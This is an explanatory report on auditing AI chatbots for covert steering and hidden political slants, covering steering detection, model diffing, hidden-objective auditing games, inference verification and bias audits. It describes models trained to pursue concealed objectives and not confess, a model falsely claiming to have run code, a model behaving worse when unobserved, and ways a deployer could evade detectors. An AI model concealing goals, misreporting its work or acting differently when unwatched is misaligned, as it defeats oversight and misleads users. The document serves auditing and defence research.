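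One idea is to have the model report when it is being steered. In experiments first published in November 2025 and later revised, researchers tested whether models could learn this ability, which they call steering awareness. They used seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and built vectors for 500 concepts, using the average activation on 152 everyday words, such as "table" and "bottle", as a neutral baseline. During fine-tuning, they added these vectors at strengths from 0.5 to 16 and trained the models to report whether a vector was present and which concept it stood for. They also included an equal number of counterexamples, including some with no vector and some with only noise, to train the models when to answer no.

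The researchers then tried up to 121 new concepts. The best model, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, detected 95.5% of the vectors and identified the concept 71.2% of the time. It raised no false alarms in 125 trials without a vector, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.4%. A Llama model with eight billion parameters detected 43% of the vectors.

Detection depends on strength in a way the researchers derive from a standard statistical model. Activations vary from prompt to prompt even without steering, so a vector stands out only if it is large compared with that variation:

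signal-to-noise ratio = strength × √(*v*ᵀΣ⁻¹*v*)

Here *v* is the vector and Σ describes how much the activations normally vary. If the numbers in an activation vary independently, the value under the square root is calculated by dividing each number in *v* by the standard deviation of the corresponding number in the activations, squaring the results and adding them up. For the warmth vector (0.6, −0.1) from the two-number example, if the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.2, the square root is √(2² + 0.5²), or about 2.06. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate raises an alarm when its reading is at least 2.33, so its chance of catching the vector is Φ(ratio − 2.33), where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value.

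| Strength | Signal-to-noise ratio | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 10% |
| 1 | 2.06 | 40% |
| 2 | 4.12 | 96% |

Detection rose just as steeply in the experiments, from 0% at strength 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. These strengths can't be compared directly with those in the UK trial, because the vectors differ in length. But this method misses weak vectors, which a deployer would use to produce only a slight slant.

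Models without the special training almost never detect a vector. Trained models detect vectors that point in nearly the same direction as those they learned from, including some that engineers built by other methods. But they detect close to 0% of vectors from methods such as principal component analysis, which picks out the directions in which activations vary most. A deployer could avoid detection by choosing such a method, provided the resulting vector still produced the trait it wanted.

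Detecting a steering vector didn't help the models resist it. The trained models were 4 to 25 percentage points more susceptible to steering on factual questions than the originals. They also lost some general ability and complied with harmful requests 22 percentage points more often, even without steering. A company that covertly steered its chatbot would have no reason to accept these drawbacks to reveal what it was doing.

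### Subtracting one copy from another

An auditor who has the unsteered weights and can read the running system's activations doesn't need the model to report anything. They can run the same text through both copies and subtract the activations layer by layer. At the first layer where the copies differ,

difference = strength × vector

Using the same prompt removes the normal variation between prompts, so the only remaining noise is small rounding differences. Even a weak steering vector should be visible, along with the layer where it was added.

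This works only if the auditor's copy is unsteered. If the company has saved the vector into the model file as a bias, both copies contain it and the difference between them is zero. The auditor then needs a version from before the change, as they would for a trait that came from training.

Researchers call the comparison of two models "model diffing". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes it as a search for differences in the models' features or in the circuits that connect them. Subtracting one model's file from the other's would reveal a single altered bias term, but an ordinary update changes billions of weights, and the raw differences mean little to a person.

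A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that makes the internals of two models easier to read by learning one dictionary of features for both. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) divided the dictionary into features that only the first model can use, features that only the second can use, and shared ones. They trained the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, without specifying what to look for. They found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Steering with the Qwen feature turned censorship of topics sensitive in China on and off, and steering with the Llama feature made Llama assert American superiority.

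This is encouraging for anyone looking for a political slant, because most tests require the auditor to suspect a particular slant beforehand. On artificial data with known answers, the divided dictionary usually found more real differences than an ordinary crosscoder, but it also produced more false alarms, which someone would have to sort through.

Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could have flagged GPT-4o's flattery before the April 2025 release. It might well have caught the increase in that update. But the March version that OpenAI restored was already too flattering, and comparing the two would have shown only the increase. An auditor would want to compare against several earlier versions, including at least one from before the trait appeared.

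### Searching for a hidden aim

Sometimes an auditor knows that a model behaves oddly but not why. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) made this problem into a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the reward models that grade answers during training. This produced dozens of strange habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking users for tips, and four teams of researchers had to find the single objective behind them. Three teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

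People who know the answer can't play again, so Anthropic gave the game to AI agents. Its paper *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that a single agent found the aim 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used the game to develop the agents, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar model. Interpretability tools and a search through the training data were the most useful resources.

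The auditing game is much harder without the training data. In a version described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors without that data won less than 3% of the time with earlier interpretability tools, and 12% to 15% of the time with a tool by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that translates activations into sentences. The tool sometimes invents details, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and checks them by other means. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that training such tools for longer could make them worse at some auditing tasks.

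### Fourteen hidden behaviors

A game with one model says little about audits in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, giving each one of 14 hidden behaviors and training it not to confess. Several are close to what a manipulative deployer might want:

- flattering every user
- deferring to users who are wrong
- steering conversations to make users emotionally attached
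- a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions
- scepticism about AI regulation when specific laws come up

An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The agent succeeded if any guess was right, which is a generous standard. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model might do better.

| What the agent could use in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
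|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Many different openings that the model had to continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| Many samples of what the model expected a user to write | 53.2% |
| Many raw texts for the model to complete, with no chat format | 58.0% |

The three best methods don't read activations, though they require more control over the model's input than a consumer app offers. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models and hindered with others. Honesty steering did harm because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

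Access to the model's internals helped a lot with a few behaviors. In the easiest versions of the model that was sceptical about AI regulation, the agent found the behavior in only one of 16 attempts using chat alone, compared with eight using sparse autoencoder features and 14 using an activation oracle. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes an activation oracle as a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. However, supplying many different openings worked in 15 attempts.

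Flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion were easy to find through ordinary conversation because the models showed them in so many replies. This suggests that ordinary conversation could help detect a chatbot that tries to make all its users dependent. Behaviors that appeared only on particular subjects were harder to find.

The training method also affected the results. Some models learned the behavior from documents describing it and others from example conversations, and the researchers used two methods to train the models not to confess. Success averaged 51.3% across tools for the easiest combination of methods and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

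### Testing how quickly a model learns

A trait that appears only in certain circumstances can escape an auditor who never creates them. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, look for such traits by briefly training the model to show them. They update only a small random share of the trainable weights, typically 3% to 25%. A model that already has the trait somewhere should pick it up more readily than one that has to learn it from nothing. Their measure is

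recovered share = trait score after training some weights / trait score after training all of them

In one test, a model ignored flaws in users' reasoning only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review its answers. The limited training could distinguish this model from a control model without the trait, but ten standard ways of provoking a model could not. The method also distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from the model they came from. It worked on a trait that nobody had planted as well, the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's tendency to sometimes claim it has run code when it hasn't. After training on 5% of the weights, the model's recovered share was 0.64 for this habit and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs.

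An auditor using this method has to guess the trait but doesn't have to guess what triggers it. They might therefore detect flattery without knowing that it appears only in answers about physics, as in the preference data that Bhalla and colleagues studied. Kane and colleagues haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit. The method also requires the model's weights or a special form of fine-tuning access, and a control model or control behaviors to compare the score with.

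### The Model Organism Lottery

Most of these success rates come from models that researchers altered on purpose, called model organisms. The title of *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a reason to worry about such tests. If training on a narrow subject leaves unusually clear traces, tools that find them may fail on a model that acquired the same trait through more ordinary training.

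Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this with 61 models of about one billion parameters. Each had one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military discussions. The researchers used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. In the most realistic method, they worked the habit into preference data the model would have learned from anyway. They also distilled 96 models, training them to imitate the answers of altered ones.

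The test used activation oracles to examine each model's activations on unrelated text. A second language model then had to identify the habit without being told what it was.

| How the model acquired the habit | Habit identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, with the habit worked into ordinary preference data | 10.8% |
| Imitating an altered model, average | 16.3% |
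| Imitating a model altered by separate preference training | 6.0% |

An audit's chance of success could therefore change severalfold while the model's visible behavior stayed almost the same. The training methods couldn't be ranked reliably, because their order changed with the habit, the auditing tool and the original model. *AuditBench* had already shown that training affects audit success, but it hadn't matched the models on how strongly they displayed their behaviors.

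The preference for Italian food is the habit most like a commercial bias, such as recommending one company's products. If a deployer added such a bias during its normal post-training, it might leave fewer traces than are found in most test models. But the models in this experiment were tiny, and larger ones with more serious traits might give different results.

Tests on traits that nobody planted give another reason for caution. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviors from models answering real users' prompts, then asked an AI agent to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behavior. Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and the activation-to-text tool all failed to improve its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier games with planted traits. The tools usually detected both the concept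 in the prompt and the behavior, but almost never the connection between them. They may still be useful for audits, since discovering a hidden trait is a different task from predicting the effect of an edit.

An audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden slant, and weaker still if the company has trained the model against the auditor's tools. A positive finding is stronger evidence, because the auditor can check it by steering the model with the suspected feature or questioning it about the subject.

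### What a company would have to hand over

Szablewski and colleagues found that the strongest results generally required a reference model. They note that many leading models have no obvious one. The company that trained the model, however, usually has earlier versions in storage. A serious audit would need these and several other things:

| From the deployer | What it lets the auditor do |
|---|---|
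| The weights that users are served, including any small add-on sets | Run every test on the right model |
| Each steering vector, with its layer, strength and token positions, and any rule or probe that switches it on | Reproduce what different users get |
| Hidden prompts and any system that selects among candidate replies | Separate the effects of text from those of the model |
| Training data, the weight given to each reward, and earlier versions | Trace when and how a trait appeared |
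| Proof that the audited system is the one in use | Apply the findings to real users |

Auditors can easily overlook the rule that determines when a system applies a steering vector. A company could add a vector only for users whom a probe identifies as lonely, and an auditor who tested the system with ordinary questions would not see the vector's effects. Even with complete technical records, an auditor would also need the company's internal messages to establish its purpose.

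### Proof that users get the audited model

A company could give the auditor one model and its users another. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 test of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those from Meta's released weights. Some of the differences may have come from compressing the models to save money, but customers had no simple way to know.

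That test compared many answers from a service with many from a trusted copy of the model, and an auditor who had received the weights could do the same. Zhou and colleagues found that, of the checks on which model is running, customers could carry out only this one on their own. But tests on outputs alone have trouble detecting small changes, and a company can make them less sensitive by switching models for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that no software-based method reliably catches a determined provider, and that trusted hardware is the strongest option.

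A trusted hardware chip isolates the model from the company's other software and signs a hash of what it has loaded, a short code that changes if even one number in a file changes. The auditor publishes the hash of the system they examined, and a user's device checks that the signed hash matches. Adding a steering vector to the weights or the code would change the hash. The approved software must also prevent the company from loading a vector from elsewhere after the check.

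Trusted hardware is practical now. Zhou and colleagues report that the protected mode on Nvidia's Hopper chips slows most language model requests by less than 7%, and Apple's Private Cloud Compute already combines signed hardware reports with published software. Users still have to trust the chip maker, and researchers have broken some earlier forms of trusted hardware. The company running the model also has to turn the protection on, since its customers can't.

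Checking only parts of the computation afterwards is a compromise that takes fewer resources. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a scheme in which the provider records hashed activations at the boundaries between blocks of layers, and the client recomputes a selected block in trusted hardware. If a company secretly added a vector in one of eight blocks, a randomly chosen check would have a one in eight chance of covering that block. Twenty checks on different answers would catch the change about 93% of the time, provided the company couldn't predict which block the client would choose.

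Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust a chip. They let anyone verify that a particular model produced an answer, and some do so without revealing the weights. The main difficulty is the computing time they require. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an early system, zkLLM, needs 388 seconds to prove one run of a seven-billion-parameter Llama model. Newer systems are much faster. The rates in *Sable* (2026) imply roughly 15 to 24 seconds per 1,000 tokens for a 32-billion-parameter model. However, *Sable* doesn't yet keep the weights secret, and a company with a closed model would insist on that.

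Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, aims to prove that answers from closed models were computed correctly in the setup companies actually use, including the hidden prompt and the rule for picking tokens. His prototype took about 450 seconds of GPU time to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. To save work, the system checks a random sample of the computation. By default, it guarantees detection only when at least half of some part of the computation, measured by compute used, is wrong, which is enough to catch a company that substitutes a cheaper model.

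Song's threshold is probably too high to catch steering. Adding a vector is one small operation in one layer, and the later layers then process the altered activations correctly, so the incorrect part of the computation would fall far below the threshold. A proof of every step would reject an undeclared vector, unless the vector was already in the model the company had committed to.

Even a perfect proof shows only that the service runs a particular model. If the company had saved the steering vector into the weights before the audit, the hash would match and the proof would succeed, so users would have to rely on the auditor having found the vector. Zhou and colleagues conclude that customers currently can't adopt any of the hardware or cryptographic protections against a provider without that provider's cooperation.

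## Audits from the outside

Investigators can study a chatbot's answers even if the company won't help them. Users happened to notice Grok's digressions and GPT-4o's flattery, but finding a slight slant takes planning. Investigators have to ask the same questions many times, under conditions that differ in one known way, and measure whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain.

### 160 people's own ChatGPT accounts

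*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project, describes what is probably the most realistic political audit so far. The project recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five US states with competitive Senate races between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the midterm elections. Participants installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own accounts. Political scientists had chosen the questions, which covered candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Participants told the researchers which party they supported. The researchers didn't share this with ChatGPT, though it may have inferred it from earlier conversations.

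The extension asked each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Memory uses a user's past conversations to tailor new answers. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer on a scale from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They received the four answers together in random order, with no indication of which had used memory.

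The repeats matter because ChatGPT never answers in exactly the same way twice. The researchers therefore subtracted the ordinary variation:

memory effect = average gap between answers with and without memory − average gap between answers in the same setting

Suppose the two answers given with memory have scores of 2 and 1, and the two given without it have scores of 0 and −1. The four gaps between an answer with memory and an answer without it are 2, 3, 1 and 2, which average 2. Answers in the same setting differ by 1, and subtracting this from 2 gives a memory effect of 1 point.

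The actual effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points, which is about the same as one answer in ten moving by one point. It was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). With memory on, answers also moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, though this result is less certain (p < 0.05).

Some individual answers moved much further. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got voting advice rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. For a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, the rating went from 0 to −3, and the answer with memory recommended the Democratic candidate. The judges found only two such recommendations in 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The slant seemed to come mostly from what the answers emphasised, since sources and tone hardly differed. In *What does ChatGPT say about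 the election?*, a Nieman Lab item on the audit, Tameez (2026) quotes the finding that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

The researchers call their figures preliminary. They measured answers to their own questions rather than to participants' questions, and they did not test whether anyone's views changed. The AI judges might also all overlook the same things, and seeing all four answers side by side may have led them to exaggerate small differences. Nothing in the results suggests that OpenAI wanted the slant, which a model that tailors its answers to people could produce without anyone intending it.

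The comparison's main limitation in detecting covert influence is that if a company applied the same steering vector with memory on and off, the vector would affect all four answers and largely cancel out. Turning memory off also doesn't make the user anonymous. According to the project, the model often still has access to the user's full name, general location and some data on how they use the service.

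### One sentence about the user

The Princeton researchers couldn't see what ChatGPT remembered about each person, so they couldn't say which memories mattered. To find out, Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, gave up some realism and ran three OpenAI and three Anthropic models in open software. This let him keep everything fixed except the memory, a single sentence about the user. Each model answered five questions about the midterms, always with the same ten search results for a given question. Hagar tested ten versions of the memory, including one with no memory at all, and repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 trials.

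| What the memory said about the user | Change in the sources cited, compared with no memory |
|---|---|
| Likes to read a named publisher | That publisher was among the first three sources in 33 to 39 more answers per 100 |
| Identifies as a Republican | First three sources moved right by 0.125 |
| Identifies as a Democrat | First three sources moved left by 0.035 (not significant) |
| Distrusts mainstream media and has a theory about the election's integrity | First three sources moved right by 0.123, and 6.3 more answers per 100 cited a misinformation article |
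| Works as a professor or a real estate broker | No significant change |
| Keeps a houseplant | No detectable change |

The balance runs from −1, where all the sources lean left, to 1, where all lean right. A shift of 0.125 is like swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in about a fifth of answers. The average for misinformation combines very different results across models. Claude Opus 5.5 cited the misleading article in 24% of answers without memory and 54% with the sentence about distrust, while the OpenAI models never cited it.

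Hagar found clear changes in sources where the Princeton audit found almost none. One likely reason is that the memories in his study stated a preference outright and appeared immediately before the question, whereas a real account may hold hundreds of details unrelated to politics. ChatGPT also adds its own instructions and tools. Hagar can identify what caused the changes he saw but not how often they happen to real users, and the Princeton audit has the opposite problem.

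### Why a new account can miss the tilt

Most audits send their questions through a programming interface or a new account, where the model has no history to draw on, so the results can misrepresent what users get. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites research by Wang and colleagues in which, because of personalisation, identical prompts drew different responses from a bare model and from real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions. Companies can also cite this difference to dismiss an audit. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) says that when Convovo reported that OpenAI's model nearly always picked Democrats, OpenAI replied that a test of the developer interface doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

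Averaging over real users can still hide the effect of memory. If memory moves the answers Democrats get one way and the answers Republicans get the other, a sample with equal numbers of each will show little overall shift. The Princeton team could see the pattern only because it had asked people for their party.

Researchers can also invent users. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) used ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions to give it different political personas. Simply telling a model about oneself can be enough to change its answers. Fortune (2025) reported that in the *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, statements such as "I am a Democrat" tended to sway the answers to varying degrees. But an invented user exposes a targeted tilt only if they have the trait that triggers it. Ten yes-or-no traits give 1,024 kinds of user,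 and a company could choose a trait that no researcher has thought of, such as having recently mentioned a divorce.

### Reading the user from the activations

A company can single people out without a stated trait or a saved memory. Chen, Wu and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). They trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B. To do this, they had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user played a given type of person. After the user's last message, they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and fitted the probes to the activations at its last token. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

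They then changed what the model assumed about the user. They took steering vectors from a second set of probes, fitted to the end of the user's message, and added them at strength 8 in ten of the middle and later layers. For each trait, they asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on that trait and steered the model towards two contrasting users. GPT-4 then guessed which answer was meant for which user, and was right 93% to 100% of the time.

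When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model at first offered both direct and connecting flights. After Chen and colleagues set the user's status to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights. A user who saw only that answer would have had no reason to suspect that a wealthier user was getting a different one.

The probes' accuracy can't show whether the model represents its user internally, because the role-played users revealed their traits in what they wrote. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a simple classifier on the words of the same conversations, without any activations, and it scored 92% to 98%. This objection doesn't apply to the steering results, which show that the vectors changed the answers. It also does little to reduce concerns about misuse, because a company could target users by age whether it read the age from activations or from text. However, real users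 probably reveal less about themselves than the role-played ones did.

Newer work covers more traits and models. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) used probes for age, gender, race and socioeconomic status to study how stereotypes shape what models assume about people. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) read 13 attributes from three open models of seven or eight billion parameters and built steering vectors for those attributes. These papers don't show that any company targets users in this way, but an audit that treats every user alike could not rule it out.

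### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose an auditor classifies each answer as slanted or not and compares the share in two versions of a chatbot. With the usual standards, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference, the number of answers needed from each version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution. For a rise from 50% to 55%, this gives 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025, or about 1,600.

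| Share of slanted answers | Answers needed from each version |
|---|---|
| 50% → 70% | about 90 |
| 50% → 60% | about 400 |
| 50% → 55% | about 1,600 |
| 50% → 51% | about 40,000 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes roughly four times as many answers. An auditor can afford to collect 40,000 answers through a programming interface, but collecting them from real accounts is barely practical, since 160 participants would each have to supply 250 answers for every version. The Princeton team could detect a small effect with far fewer answers because it used graded ratings and compared each person's answers with one another, which removes much of the variation.

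The formula also assumes that the answers are independent and correctly classified. If an auditor asks each question 20 times, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.2, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8, from 1,600 answers to about 7,500. A judge that misclassifies 10% of answers in each direction also raises the number, because it reduces a real shift of five points to a measured shift of four. Detecting that smaller shift takes about 2,400 answers even if they are independent. Auditors can use a smaller set of human ratings to correct such errors. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) develops statistical methods for this, and its main example is whether models answer factual questions about candidates differently depending on what they assume about the user's beliefs.

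Targeting makes a shift much harder to find. If a company raises the share of slanted answers from 50% to 70% for only 5% of its users, the overall share rises by one percentage point. An auditor who samples from all users needs about 40,000 answers from each version to detect the shift, while one who knows which users to compare needs about 90.

### Testing whether a model has changed

An auditor who doesn't know what kind of slant to look for can ask a simpler question, namely whether the model is still the one that answered last month. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two batches of answers to the same prompts. They measure how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. The test score is

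difference = average similarity within the old batch + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between batches

If two answers from the same batch match at 12 positions on average, and answers from different batches match at 9, the score is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To see whether a score of 6 could arise by chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the batches and recalculates the score. With about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts, the test detected typical alterations, such as compression or watermarking, a median of 77.4% of the time, and such an audit cost less than a dollar.

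The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Training a slant into a model may therefore leave traces in its answers on unrelated subjects. But if a company switches on a steering vector only for certain topics or users, the model's other answers would show no trace of it.

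Other tests use style or the probabilities of single tokens. *You've Changed* (2025) measures psychological and linguistic features of each text and compares their distributions in old and new answers, which might work for detecting a change in warmth. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) track the probabilities that a service reports for each token. Their method can detect a single step of fine-tuning at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods, but many services don't report these probabilities.

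Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid the need for them by looking for prompts on which the model is almost exactly undecided between two first tokens. They then set the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, as low as it will go. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, and a change to the model adds 0.01 to one of them:

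new probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.01 / temperature))

At a temperature of 1, the favoured token's probability rises only from 50% to 50.2%, but at 0.001 it rises to more than 99.99%, so repeating the prompt a few times reveals the change. On most services, the team could find prompts this evenly balanced with fewer than 1,500 requests. It tried the method on 131 endpoints, the addresses through which software reaches companies' models. Monitoring cost a thirtieth as much as with comparable methods.

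These tests respond to a new system prompt, a steering vector, further training or different hardware, but they don't identify which one caused the change. The cause may well be innocent. Chauvin and colleagues point to faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that degraded up to 16% of requests to one Claude model and went undetected for weeks. The tests also miss any slant that was already present at the first measurement. The single-token method needs control over the temperature, which consumer apps rarely give, so it could miss a change that a company made to its app but not to its developer interface.

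### The companies' own bias tests

Tests for political bias try to measure the slant itself. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published in October of that year, uses about 500 questions. They cover 100 topics, each in five wordings that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A version of GPT-5 scores the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults:

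- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying it
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for political bias than earlier ones. Charged questions drew more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions drew the most. The company also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of replies showed any sign of political bias. But most questions to ChatGPT aren't about politics. If 1% of replies concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that up to 1% of the political replies were biased. Outsiders can't run this check on real traffic, which is the part of the test most likely to include personalised answers. OpenAI also left out web search behaviour, so its test would miss the changes in sources that Hagar found.

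A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gave models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as one for an essay supporting Democratic healthcare policy and another supporting the Republican alternative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the model had helped both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, two Anthropic models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

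Anthropic published its questions and grading instructions, so others can check the results, but a company could also use them to train its model to pass. The comparison wasn't quite equal, because Claude ran with a system prompt that asked for even-handedness while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic says such prompts can make an appreciable difference. The test covered single answers, mostly on American politics. GPT-5, used as a second judge, agreed with Claude on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement among human raters. The two judges differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite, neutral reply that hadn't done what the user asked, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*.

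### Neutral compared with what?

OpenAI's figure contrasts sharply with The Washington Post's 2026 test, in which OpenAI's model gave one-sided, left-leaning answers to 80% of a set of political questions. Google's Gemini presented both sides in more than 90% of its answers, according to Digital Trends. OpenAI's figure and the Post's result can both be right, since the Post asked only about contested subjects while OpenAI's figure covers all of ChatGPT's traffic. They also use different definitions of bias. The Post's test counts a short answer that takes a side as slanted, even if most experts would give the same answer.

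Giving both sides equal space isn't obviously neutral either. If the evidence on a tariff reflects badly on the party that imposed it, an accurate answer will favour the other party, and a judge using the Princeton scale could rate it as slanted. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias or way to measure it. In OpenAI's test, even the reference answers that the company wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero for bias. A company accused of slanting its chatbot can therefore reply that it has only corrected an earlier slant, and counting slanted answers won't settle the dispute.

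Auditors can avoid part of the dispute by comparing a chatbot's answers with its earlier ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, argues for asking models political questions daily or weekly and saving the answers, partly to catch changes that companies don't announce. MIT researchers did something similar for the midterms with the LLM Election Observatory, a public dashboard described in *Q&A* (Abazorius, 2026). A journalist or a court can use such a record to see roughly when the answers changed, and so which of the company's internal messages to ask for. The record doesn't establish whether the first answers were fair or why later ones differ.

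## Telling users what a chatbot is trying to do: the 2026 experiment

Audits rely on experts who know what to look for, and their findings usually come after users have had their conversations. A deployer could instead tell users beforehand that they are talking to an AI (identity disclosure), or also tell them what it has set the AI to achieve (intent disclosure). Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared the two and found that only intent disclosure made a chatbot less persuasive. Their chatbot followed written instructions, so the experiment is not evidence about activation steering.

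### One chatbot, three conditions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recruited 1,500 UK adults in the last week of July 2026, days before an EU rule on identity disclosure for chatbots took effect. Each person answered three questions about one of 60 policies, and the answers gave a score from 0 (opposition) to 100 (support). They then talked for two to six rounds with a chatbot that argued for the policy, and answered the questions again. The survey described the chatbot as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and used the fact-based instructions that had worked best in the 2025 persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues. Those instructions included an order not to reveal its goal.

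The researchers randomly assigned people to three conditions:

- The control group saw an ordinary chat window.
- The label group first saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, and banners repeated the message throughout the chat.
- The intent group saw the same card with an added warning that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion". The card also gave the position it would argue for, quoted its instructions and explained that it had orders to hide its aim.

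People had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds. The chatbot's server never received information about which notice each person had seen, so the chatbot could not adapt to the notice.

| | No notice | AI label | AI label plus aim and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the policy, in points | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot | 98% | 99% | 99% |
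| Openly disagreed with the chatbot in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The control group's higher initial support accounts for the whole half-point gap between the control and label groups. The control group started 1.7 points higher, and each extra point of initial support went with a gain about 0.3 points smaller. After adjusting for this, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points. The intent notice reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with either other condition.

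### Why the AI label made no difference

An imprecise experiment can produce an estimate near zero even when a label has a real effect, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran an equivalence test. They decided in advance to treat effects smaller than 3.7 points as negligible, then checked whether the data ruled out anything larger in either direction. The 90% interval ran from −1.97 to 2.08 points, well inside those limits. Even at the lower end, the label would have removed only about a sixth of the chatbot's effect.

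Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, so they had not overlooked it. The more likely explanation is that it told them nothing new. In the control group, which saw no AI label, 98% knew they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% remembered seeing an AI label.

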